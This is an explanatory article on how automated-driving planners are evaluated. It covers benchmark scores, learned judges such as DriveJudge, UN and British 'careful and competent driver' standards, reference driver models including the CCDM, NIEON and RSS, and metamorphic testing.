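Differences at the top of the ranking are small. The second-best published method scored 8.079 and the tenth 7.856. The gap between first and second equals one 2-point fault avoided in about every 36 scenes. It could equally come from a few plans falling just inside a tolerance zone instead of just outside it.

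### Including wrong manoeuvres among the references

One remedy for the crash that scores 10 is to tell the benchmark what a crash looks like. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, introduced KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany. Each has three reference trajectories, drawn from five categories with fixed scores:

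| Closest reference | Highest score |
|---|---|
| What the expert driver did | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre, about 20% faster or slower | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| No match | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

A plan loses up to 2 points for a jerky or winding path, unless it matches one of the last two categories. A plan that partially matches one of the first three categories earns partial credit, but never less than an unmatched plan would get.

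A labelled crash lets the score go down to zero, which the RFS can't do under Xu and colleagues' rules. But with three references per scene, the benchmark can include only some possible mistakes. For example, if the labelled crash is a path straight into the back of the van, a plan that clips the van's corner while passing is still closer to the expert's path than to the labelled one.

Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop results in the CARLA simulator and found a correlation of 0.59. The correlation for L2 error was −0.45, which is negative as desired because a lower error is meant to indicate better driving. The new score accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results, and L2 error for about 20%. The comparison used drives from only one planner, SimLingo, so it shows how well the score identifies scenes where that planner drives badly, not how well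 it ranks different planners.

Wagner and colleagues ran seven driving models on the test scenes, and five of them had a median score of exactly 3.5, the score for an unmatched plan. They interpret the typical average of about 4 as a sign that models drive safely but ignore their instructions, because plans that do so score 4. But a mixture of unmatched plans and a few good matches could also average about 4, so the average doesn't show what the models usually did wrong.

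The categories also build in debatable judgements. A car that turns left safely when told to turn right gets 4, while one that turns right 20% too fast gets 7. A passenger might agree with that ranking, but a pedestrian at the junction probably wouldn't. A planner that drives 20% slower than the expert loses 3 points even if the expert was going too fast for the conditions.

### Training a model to judge

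Human ratings are expensive, and those described so far apply only to scenes already rated. A trained model could grade any trajectory in any scene. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two trajectories. It took NAVSIM scenes where the recorded driver scored poorly on lane keeping or progress, and paired the recorded trajectory with an alternative from a fixed list.

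The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded others that were too ambiguous. DriveCritic matched these labels 76.0% of the time, against 41.4% for EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score. The low EPDMS figure partly reflects the choice of scenes, since Song and colleagues had looked for cases where its checks seemed to misjudge human drivers. The labeller preferred the recorded trajectory in 912 pairs, so always choosing it would have matched the labels 78.2% of the time, more often than DriveCritic did. DriveCritic's input didn't identify the recorded trajectory, so its task was harder, but the 78.2% figure shows how closely the labeller's preferences follow the recordings.

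Song and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one annotator and didn't measure agreement between raters. This matters because the median participant in Helou and colleagues' much larger study agreed with the group only 84% of the time.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie et al., 2026) combines a vision-language model with written checks. The model selects which of seven checks to apply, based on the scene and the proposed trajectory. Ordinary software then calculates the selected checks and combines them much as EPDMS does. For example, when a car passes a stopped van, the model can switch off the checks for lane keeping and driving direction. The pass then no longer scores zero for being on the wrong side of the road, but it still scores zero if the car hits somebody, provided the model leaves the collision check on.

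To train it, Sun and colleagues searched more than 300,000 driving clips for moments when human drivers did poorly on the written checks. Annotators judged only whether the driving at each moment was reasonable in the circumstances. This produced 33,577 two-second samples from 10,732 longer segments, with 15.3% of the samples labelled as failures. Annotators accepted one driver's crossing of a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck, but failed another driver for staying in the opposite lane "too long". The example gives no limit in seconds.

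The high approval rate shows that a low score on these written checks is weak evidence that a person drove badly. It doesn't mean that the checks are usually wrong, because the team selected only driving that had failed them.

If a driver failed a check but the annotator found the driving reasonable, the check is labelled in the training data as not applying there. If the annotator found the driving unreasonable, every check applies. EPDMS's human filter waives a penalty if the recorded driver broke the same rule, whereas DriveJudge learns to waive it where a person found the driving reasonable. This is an improvement, since the planner is no longer excused for a mistake just because the recorded driver also made it.

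The seven checks still limit what the judge can detect. One of the failures in the data is a car running a red light, but none of the checks covers traffic lights. Even when Sun and colleagues used the annotators' answers to decide which checks to apply, the resulting scores matched those answers only 93.8% of the time.

### How well DriveJudge agrees with people

The first test measures how well a score separates reasonable from unreasonable driving on 1,083 samples, 23.3% of which are failures. It uses AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen reasonable sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50. The second test uses a filtered set of DriveCritic's pairs to check whether the score is higher for the trajectory that the labeller preferred.

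| Judge | Reasonable or not (AUC) | Preferred trajectory chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | – | 70.53% |
| EPDMS | 57.67 | 56.50% |
| Trained image classifier | 58.39 | 64.80% |
| DriveCritic | – | 76.33% |
| DriveJudge | 78.90 | 82.83% |

Displacement error can't take the first test, because every sample is a recorded human drive and would have an error of zero.

DriveJudge clearly predicts the annotators' answers better than the others, but in absolute terms the gain is smaller than the AUC suggests. At its best threshold it classified 84.0% of the samples correctly, while labelling every sample reasonable would have been correct for 76.7%. The comparison also puts EPDMS at a disadvantage, because all the samples come from driving that its checks had marked down. EPDMS would probably have a higher AUC on an ordinary mixture of good and bad driving.

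Sun and colleagues also tested which parts of the method help. A vision-language model that graded driving without training on the annotators' answers had an AUC of 50.06, no better than guessing. Training it on those answers raised the AUC to 68.67. Adding the written checks, which contribute precise measurements, produced a smaller version of DriveJudge with an AUC of 77.95. Most of the improvement comes from the human labels.

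Sun and colleagues scored eight versions of existing planners with both DriveJudge and EPDMS. The two rankings were the same except that third and fourth place swapped. DriveJudge gave every planner a higher score, and Sun and colleagues suggest that EPDMS undervalues current planners. That may be true, but a judge trained to switch off failed checks will tend to give higher scores anyway.

### Removing the pairs without a clear preference

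Before running the second test, Sun and colleagues removed 304 of DriveCritic's 1,166 pairs because neither trajectory was clearly better. In their typical example, the car creeps forward in one trajectory and stays still in the other. They argue that forcing a choice between two equally reasonable trajectories adds noise. A judge shouldn't be penalised for disagreeing with an arbitrary choice, and one trained on such pairs may learn meaningless preferences.

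The published counts suggest that the removal wasn't neutral. Displacement error always ranks the recorded trajectory first, since its distance from itself is zero, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the labeller preferred the recording. That share was 912 of 1,166 pairs before the removal and 70.53% of 862, or 608 pairs, afterwards. Both the total and the number of pairs in which the labeller preferred the recording fell by 304, so the labeller must have preferred the recording in every removed pair.

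DriveCritic's data contain two kinds of pair. In 663 pairs, the two trajectories trade lane keeping against progress, and the labeller preferred the recording in 608. In the other 503, the recorded driver made less progress than the alternative, and the labeller preferred the recording in 304, exactly the number of pairs removed. The EPDMS results are also consistent with the removal of these 304 pairs. EPDMS always prefers the faster trajectory in the second kind of pair, so it would have been wrong on all 304. Dropping them would raise its accuracy from 41.4% to about 56.0%, close to the 56.50% that Sun and colleagues report.

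If those were the pairs removed, the faster trajectory is the right answer in all 199 remaining pairs that differ only in progress, so a judge could get them all right by always preferring the car that gets further. The test would contain no case in which a person preferred the more cautious car for its caution alone, although the original labeller found 304 such cases.

Some of those preferences may well have been arbitrary. With one label per pair, nobody can tell a tie from a slight but real preference for caution. A driver behind the delivery van does have to choose between creeping forward and staying still. A test that leaves out such pairs measures how well a judge handles clear cases, so the 82.83% result is weak evidence of how well it handles cases in which nobody can name the best manoeuvre.

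A benchmark could instead keep these pairs and have several people label each one, with "no preference" as a permitted answer. A good judge would then have to give the two trajectories in a pair similar scores. The labels would also expose a judge that is confident where people are divided.

The removal also makes it harder to compare judges. The accuracies listed for the image classifier and for GPT-5, a general-purpose model, match those DriveCritic's paper gives for the full set of pairs. If Sun and colleagues copied them, part of the table compares accuracies measured on different sets of pairs.

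### Safety, taste or obedience

A single rating combines several things that a developer would want to know separately. In WOD-E2E, a score of 8 can mean one dangerous moment or a safe drive with two minor annoyances. KITScenes LongTail also includes obedience to the instruction in its rating, and DriveJudge's annotators decided for themselves what counted as reasonable. Song and colleagues left one comfort measure out of their analysis because comfort is subjective and hard to judge from images. Waymo's ratings would be more useful if the deductions under each heading were published, because a developer could then see whether a planner lost points for risk or for hesitation.

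Ratings are good evidence of what people find acceptable, which matters to passengers and other road users, but they are much weaker evidence of risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the choice between waiting and passing changed when the chance of a crash fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and no rater can see that difference in a video.

A model trained on ratings has the same limits, because the ratings define what it learns to treat as correct. A judge trained without human raters still depends on human judgements. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one using NAVSIM's written checks, the end point of the recorded drive, and another vision-language model's labels for whether the driving was legal. Their judge matches the legality labels 97.6% of the time, but this measures agreement with the other model, which could be wrong about a red light. Somebody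 also had to decide how serious it is to cross a solid line, since the labelling rules give half marks for it whatever the reason.

A trained judge can't serve as an independent standard unless it predicts something its labels didn't determine, such as which planners crash more often in closed-loop tests. Sun and colleagues haven't yet tested DriveJudge in closed loop. Until somebody does, its main advantage is that it can apply the annotators' standard to far more driving than they could watch. If the annotators rated blind passes highly because nobody happened to be coming, the judge will probably rate them highly too, and grading more trajectories won't reveal the mistake.

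## The careful and competent driver as a standard for safety approval

People who rate trajectories compare them with their own idea of a good driver, and regulators have written a similar idea into law. Authorities deciding whether to allow an automated vehicle on public roads increasingly use the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver, or in Britain a "careful and competent" one. The phrase doesn't specify what such a driver would do in a given situation, so somebody has to work that out before anyone can test a vehicle against the standard.

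### The UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum that writes technical rules for vehicles adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles under two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

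Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to do so, so UN News's estimate of about a month was too early. The global technical regulation has no single starting date for manufacturers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that after a UN vote establishes the text, each country puts it into effect through its own rules.

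The draft of No. 185, which the British government quotes, requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives almost the same wording for the global regulation, which also requires the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk.

The rules don't rely mainly on tests with a pass mark. In March 2026 the co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they depend more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring after the car goes on sale, and on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. His explanation appears in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks vehicle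 regulation.)

The manufacturer therefore has to say what "careful and competent" means for its own car. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that a manufacturer can compare the car with a reference driver, show that the car has the behaviours expected of a good driver, or do both. It does not rank one method above the other. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If the adopted version keeps this flexibility, two manufacturers could meet the same legal standard by comparing their cars with quite different reference drivers.

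### Britain's search for a definition

Britain also has to define "careful and competent" for its own law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June 2026, includes a draft of these principles and describes how the government arrived at the standard.

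The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier considered three options. An automated vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver.

These options have different implications for a car behind the delivery van. The second would allow the car to wait there all day, because it would hardly ever cause a crash that was its own fault. The third applies to a total, so a fleet could pass vans recklessly if it avoided enough crashes elsewhere. Only the first concerns how a good driver would handle the street, but it doesn't specify what that driver would do.

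People who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. Some thought all three options set the standard too low, according to the joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart. The government of the day later proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

In 2025 the government asked again what "careful and competent" meant, and no clear definition emerged. People listed behaviours such as smooth control, spotting hazards early and obeying traffic law. When asked what would be *better* than careful and competent, many of them described the same behaviours. People evidently know what kind of driving the phrase refers to but don't agree on how good it has to be. Participants in six public workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and tended to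 describe it through behaviour rather than crash statistics.

The government decided to follow them. Its draft has ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards proactively, adapting to road and weather conditions, and behaving predictably. The government rejected a numerical safety target for now, mainly because British fleets will be too small to provide enough data.

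An examiner can check behaviours like these before a car goes on sale, which is an advantage over waiting for crash figures. But the principles don't determine whether the car should pass the van or wait. The first one leads back to rule 129 of the Highway Code, and the draft doesn't define when passing becomes necessary or when a road counts as clear. Responding proactively to the hazard of a blind bend favours waiting, while behaving predictably may favour passing if the driver behind expects it. The draft doesn't rank the principles, whereas a rulebook would at least have to specify which of two came first or that neither did.

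The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines the careful and competent driver more concretely for automated lane keeping, as somebody who drives well enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Researchers could observe how such people drive. Britain's driving-test agency has also adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. An examiner in the passenger seat can object to needless hesitation as well as to risk, which makes this approach better suited to the van than most. Examiners may still disagree, as the raters of recorded driving did.

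The consultation closed on 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a foundation for regulation (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The government appears not to have published its response by early December.

### A driver made of delays

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, had already defined the careful and competent driver in numbers. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car stays in its motorway lane and controls its own speed. An annex contains two reference driver models for deciding which collisions a good driver could have prevented. The manufacturer or authority runs one of these models and the automated system through the same simulated conflict. If the model avoids the crash, the automated system should too.

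Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how both models handle a cut-in, where a slower car moves from the next lane into the space just ahead of the ego vehicle. The first is called the competent and careful driver model, or CCDM. It works as follows:

1. **Noticing.** The model ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its own lane. Anything less counts as normal wandering.
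2. **Perceiving the risk.** This takes 0.4 seconds.
3. **Moving to the brake.** This takes another 0.75 seconds.
4. **Braking.** The model brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, and it never steers.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the other car at a steady 20 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m during the 1.15 seconds of delay, by another 5.5 m while the braking force builds up, and by 3.9 m more before the two speeds match. The model therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the other car leaves its wandering zone to avoid a crash. If the gap is 25 m, the model avoids the crash and the automated system should as well. If it is 18 m, the model crashes, and the collision counts as one that a competent and careful driver could not have prevented.

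The result depends largely on the delay. If the model responded half a second sooner, it would need only 16 m, and the crash at 18 m would become preventable. According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation gives no sources or reasons for its values, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background on them. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the parameters came from experiments in which trained drivers braked in emergencies.

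The delay is also the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose that car is 1.8 m wide and its lane is 3.5 m wide. When it leaves the wandering zone, its side is about 0.48 m from the lane line. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is 10 cm over the line when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.25 m into the ego vehicle's lane. A person would probably respond to the faster car sooner.

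### A driver who eases off

The second model in Regulation No. 157, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is meant to represent a driver who anticipates trouble. It predicts where the ego vehicle and another car are heading and checks whether the other car could enter the ego vehicle's path. Then it calculates two measures of danger, each between 0 and 1. The model is called "fuzzy" because it rates danger by degree instead of using a yes-or-no threshold.

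The proactive measure rises when the ego vehicle is no longer driving defensively. The critical measure rises above zero when a crash is imminent. While the critical measure is zero, the model's braking is

deceleration = 4 m/s² × proactive measure

A proactive measure of 0.25 therefore produces gentle braking at 1 m/s². Once the critical measure is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². That is weaker than the CCDM's maximum, but this model usually starts braking earlier and so needs less deceleration.

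The regulation's two models of the careful and competent driver behave very differently. One waits until another car is clearly leaving its lane and then brakes almost as hard as it can, while the other slows down as a precaution.

### Testing both models on near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues compared the two models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes. The recordings come from an American study that equipped the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers with cameras and radar. In each event, another car cut in sharply and the volunteer avoided it by braking.

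The researchers reconstructed each event and removed the volunteer's braking, so that the ego vehicle kept a constant speed. They then used each model to determine when the vehicle would brake. The other car always repeated its recorded movements.

| | Human drivers | CCDM | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
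| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The CCDM crashed in three of the 24 events where the driver's response mattered, or 13% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 32%). In the other 14 of the 38 events, nobody would have crashed even without braking. The CCDM's fixed delay probably caused the three crashes, because in all of them the other car moved sideways quickly, which is where a fixed delay should do worst.

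The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but in five events it began braking more than two seconds before the human. In one of them, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues consider the model too sensitive to small sideways movements. They mention an earlier study of ordinary motorway driving in which the model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

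A driver model that brakes too late makes an approval test too lenient, because crashes that a good driver would have prevented are counted as unavoidable. One that brakes too early makes the test too strict. It may avoid a crash by responding to a harmless drift a few seconds beforehand, and the automated car is then held at fault for not doing the same. This could push developers towards cars that brake whenever a neighbouring car wanders within its lane, which is unpleasant for passengers and unexpected for the driver behind.

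The volunteers may not have been the right people to compare the models with. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and the researchers think the group probably drove no better than average. The researchers also excluded events involving distraction, which would tend to make the group look safer. A more serious problem is that the original study found near-crashes mainly by looking for hard braking or swerving, so it would usually have missed a driver who saw the cut-in coming and eased off early. The most careful drivers are therefore the most likely to be missing, and some of the Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking may resemble theirs. The evidence against the CCDM is stronger, because a model of a careful driver shouldn't be slower to react than a fairly ordinary group of people.

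### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and already looking at the danger when it begins. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that no such person exists, since every driver sometimes looks away. When other Waymo researchers put the model into reconstructions of fatal crashes, as the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

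NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprising event until the danger is fully apparent. A car that swerves suddenly has a short ramp-up time, so the model responds to it faster than to a car that drifts across slowly. The CCDM lacks this adjustment. Waymo fitted the line to data from human drivers who were looking at the road.

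The intercept sets how strict the test is. Lowering it makes the reference driver react sooner in every scenario, which is roughly like choosing a quicker-reacting percentile of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h). The ramp-up time is 1 second, the slope is 0.6, and the driver brakes at 7 m/s².

| Intercept | Response time | Distance needed to stop | Result for the reference driver |
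|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.1 s | 26.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 0.9 s | 23.8 m | Stops in time |

An automated car that hit this pedestrian at 16 km/h would match the first reference driver but do worse than the second, even though the street and the car are the same in both comparisons. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because people outside a car are more easily hurt. It says it bases these settings on the risk it considers acceptable and tightens them over time. That may be sensible, but it means a company's judgement about acceptable risk determines what its "reasonable" driver can do.

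The model has another advantage over a human driver. In each scenario, Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose one of these without knowing how it will turn out.

Waymo compares its software with NIEON across groups of scenarios, such as those in which a vehicle crosses the car's path, rather than one scenario at a time. In each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more likely serious injuries than NIEON. If NIEON crashed in 10 scenarios out of 100 and the software in 9, the software would pass on collisions even if NIEON had avoided all 9 of the software's crashes. Judging each group separately prevents good results with other cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. Regulation No. 157's models, by contrast, help to decide whether one particular collision was preventable.

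### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, starts from a different place. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in 2017 as a formal model of safe driving. It doesn't try to reproduce a person's reactions. It specifies how much room a car must keep so that it won't cause a crash even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum distance is

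d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean the following:

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

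For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before braking, by which time it is travelling at 22 m/s, and then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m, so the minimum following distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

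| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |

A driver who kept the common two-second gap would be 40 m behind, which is dangerous according to the first row and comfortable according to the second. The formula gives an exact distance, but only after somebody decides how hard a careful driver can be relied on to brake and whether to allow for a front car with unusually good brakes. Keeping the longer distance in heavy traffic also encourages other drivers to cut in, and the ego vehicle then has to drop back again.

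The assumptions in RSS are more explicit than those in the other models, so anyone can read its four assumed values and dispute any of them. RSS is also the only one of the four models that limits ordinary driving before a conflict begins.

### Newer driver models

Two recent proposals try to make reference drivers more general. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single model of when people respond, whether they brake or swerve, and how they carry out the manoeuvre. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its experience close to what it expects and prefers. For a driver, this mostly means making progress in the right lane without harsh movements, close calls or collisions.

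The simulated driver estimates other cars' speeds from how large each car looks and how fast its image grows, and it can't detect growth below a certain threshold. It then predicts several ways the other car might move, favouring those that follow the rules of the road. When the other car breaks a rule, for example by crossing into the driver's lane, the driver stops assuming that it will follow the rules. The driver makes a new plan once enough evidence has built up that the current one is unsuitable, so its response time depends on the situation and doesn't have to be set in advance.

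The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond in two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car crossing the centre line. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car pulls out of a side road without giving way. They report that it closely reproduced the responses of people in a driving simulator. This is a better test of the model than fitting it to each scenario separately, though three kinds of conflict are still few. Even a realistic model isn't yet a standard, because if it reproduces an average driver's mistakes, a regulator would have to decide which of them a careful driver wouldn't make.

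In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) propose a driver foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on human driving. They object that the CCDM and RSS handle only one to three road users at a time and deal only with safety, which can encourage overly hesitant cars. Their model would also provide standards for comfort, progress and energy use. A developer could describe a situation and get back a reference trajectory, along with the range of speeds or decelerations that people use there. The developer could then check whether the car's speed or deceleration fell between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles for human drivers.

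They have collected more than 7.5 million trajectories from drones hovering over roads, but the work is a position paper and reports no tests of such a model. Drones record the whole scene, including vehicles that a car's own sensors would miss, but not whether a driver was looking at a phone. Britain's draft principles would require human data to represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and researchers can check only the last of these from drone footage with any confidence. A percentile also describes how common a behaviour is, so if most drivers on a street follow too closely, a car that keeps a safe distance could fall outside the normal range.

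### What drivers do, should do and get away with

Part of the difficulty is that people use "careful and competent driver" to mean different things. It can describe what good drivers actually do. The Dutch definition is close to this meaning because one could observe drivers who meet it. A model fitted to human responses is also close. Under this meaning, a common habit of good drivers is acceptable in an automated car even if the habit breaks a rule.

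The phrase can also refer to what drivers ought to do, whether or not anyone does it. Britain's draft principles mostly use this meaning, as does RSS. NIEON mixes the two meanings, because its response times come from real people but its unbroken attention doesn't. Evidence about behaviour can't settle what drivers ought to do, because the dispute may be about whose interests count. In May 2026, for instance, experts working on the UN rules discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to define animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

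Finally, the phrase can mean driving that a court would excuse, as it long has in Britain. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Regulation No. 157 similarly divides crashes into preventable and unpreventable ones, based on whether a good driver in the same position would have crashed too.

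Courts excuse people partly because human abilities are limited. Nobody blames a driver for needing about a second to respond to a pedestrian who steps out without warning. That excuse doesn't apply to an automated car that could respond in 0.3 seconds, and it seems odd to approve one that hits the pedestrian merely because a person would have. Some respondents in Britain called the standard unambitious for this reason. Industry respondents answered that nobody had defined or measured a higher one, and the government accepted this. That is a fair objection to a vague demand for superhuman driving, but a weaker one to a specific demand, since a regulator could define a higher standard by lowering NIEON's intercept or shortening the CCDM's delay.

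The readings also conflict in quiet traffic. Many good drivers roll slowly through an empty all-way stop. This is illegal, but it rarely comes before a court. A manufacturer that doesn't state which reading it uses could defend either rolling through or stopping fully as the behaviour of a careful and competent driver.

### Back to the blocked lane

The Regulation No. 157 models and NIEON all begin when something has gone wrong. This makes sense because, as Wang, Guo and colleagues argue, people show what they are capable of in critical situations, whereas routine driving shows only what they typically do. But a driver behind the delivery van faces no emergency. Nobody is cutting in, so the CCDM's response is never triggered, and there is no conflict for NIEON to respond to. Measured against these models, a car that waits until evening therefore does as well as one that passes after ten seconds.

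They can also make a bad decision to pass look acceptable. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 7 m/s when it can see only 35 m of road, and an oncoming car appears at 13 m/s. Neither has room to swerve. If both drivers respond in 1.1 seconds and then brake at 7 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 11.2 m to stop and the other car needs 26.4 m, a total of 37.6 m, so they collide. A reference driver placed in the ego vehicle at the moment the other car appeared would also have collided, so the crash looks unavoidable. But a careful driver might have stayed behind the van, and the comparison starts too late to show this. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests avoid this mistake because they cover only conflicts that somebody else starts, and the company uses other methods for the rest. Anyone who used the model to judge the decision to pass would make the mistake.

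The obvious fix is to start the comparison before the car pulls out. The reference driver would then need a rule for when to pull out, which response times and braking rates don't provide. A safe-distance formula could rule out passing with 35 m of view, provided someone chose the speed at which an unseen car might arrive. But once the view was long enough, the formula would permit both waiting and passing and wouldn't determine which was better.

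Schumann and colleagues' model might eventually help. It gives some value to actions that reduce uncertainty, and it builds on an earlier model of how drivers deal with hidden areas, so a version of it could learn to creep forward to get a better view. How long it waited would still depend on the weight given to progress over safety, which a developer also has to choose in a reward function.

Waymo's concept of drivership addresses this gap more broadly, by defining good driving as behaviour that meets society's expectations, in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. The definition covers both human and automated drivers, but allows society to expect different things of them. It fits the van case better than a braking model does, because whether to wait depends partly on what other people are entitled to expect, which an engineer can't find out by measuring reaction times alone. But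 these expectations conflict, because the passenger, the driver behind and the oncoming driver want different things from the car. Somebody would have to find out what people expect on a street like this one, and then decide which of those expectations the car should fail to meet.

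## Showing safety without naming the best manoeuvre

A tester can reject a planner that drives into the back of the van without settling these expectations. Other programs also lack a known right answer, and software engineers have for decades used tests that check them for clear errors.

### The test oracle problem

A software test runs a program on some input and checks whether the output is right. Engineers call the means of checking a test oracle. An oracle is easy to write for a program that sorts names alphabetically, but may be impractical to write for a search engine or an automated vehicle. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls this the oracle problem and notes that engineers often describe the affected programs as "untestable". *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes it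 as a major bottleneck in testing automated driving.

Partial oracles (the term used in *Retromorphic Testing*, 2023) can catch some errors even when the right output is unknown. The simplest is a condition that any acceptable behaviour must meet, such as not hitting a visible pedestrian the car could have avoided. When the car is behind the delivery van, a collision check rejects a pass that clips the van's corner but accepts both a clean pass and a wait.

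Another kind, metamorphic testing, changes the input and checks how the output changes. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) gives an example from robotics, where removing obstacles from a robot's path shouldn't add steps to its plan. If it does, at least one of the two plans was not the best available, even if nobody knows the best plan.

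For the van, a tester could run the same scene with 40 m of visible road and then with 80 m. A planner that passes the van with the shorter view should also pass it with the longer one. The tester could then add an oncoming car. A planner that waited when the road was empty shouldn't pull out now. These two checks accept a planner that needs 50 m of view and one that needs 70 m, so they don't favour either. But they also accept a planner that never passes the van, and one that always pulls out, whatever the view or traffic. A collision check would catch the planner that always pulls out, but not the one that never passes.

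### Metamorphic tests of driving software

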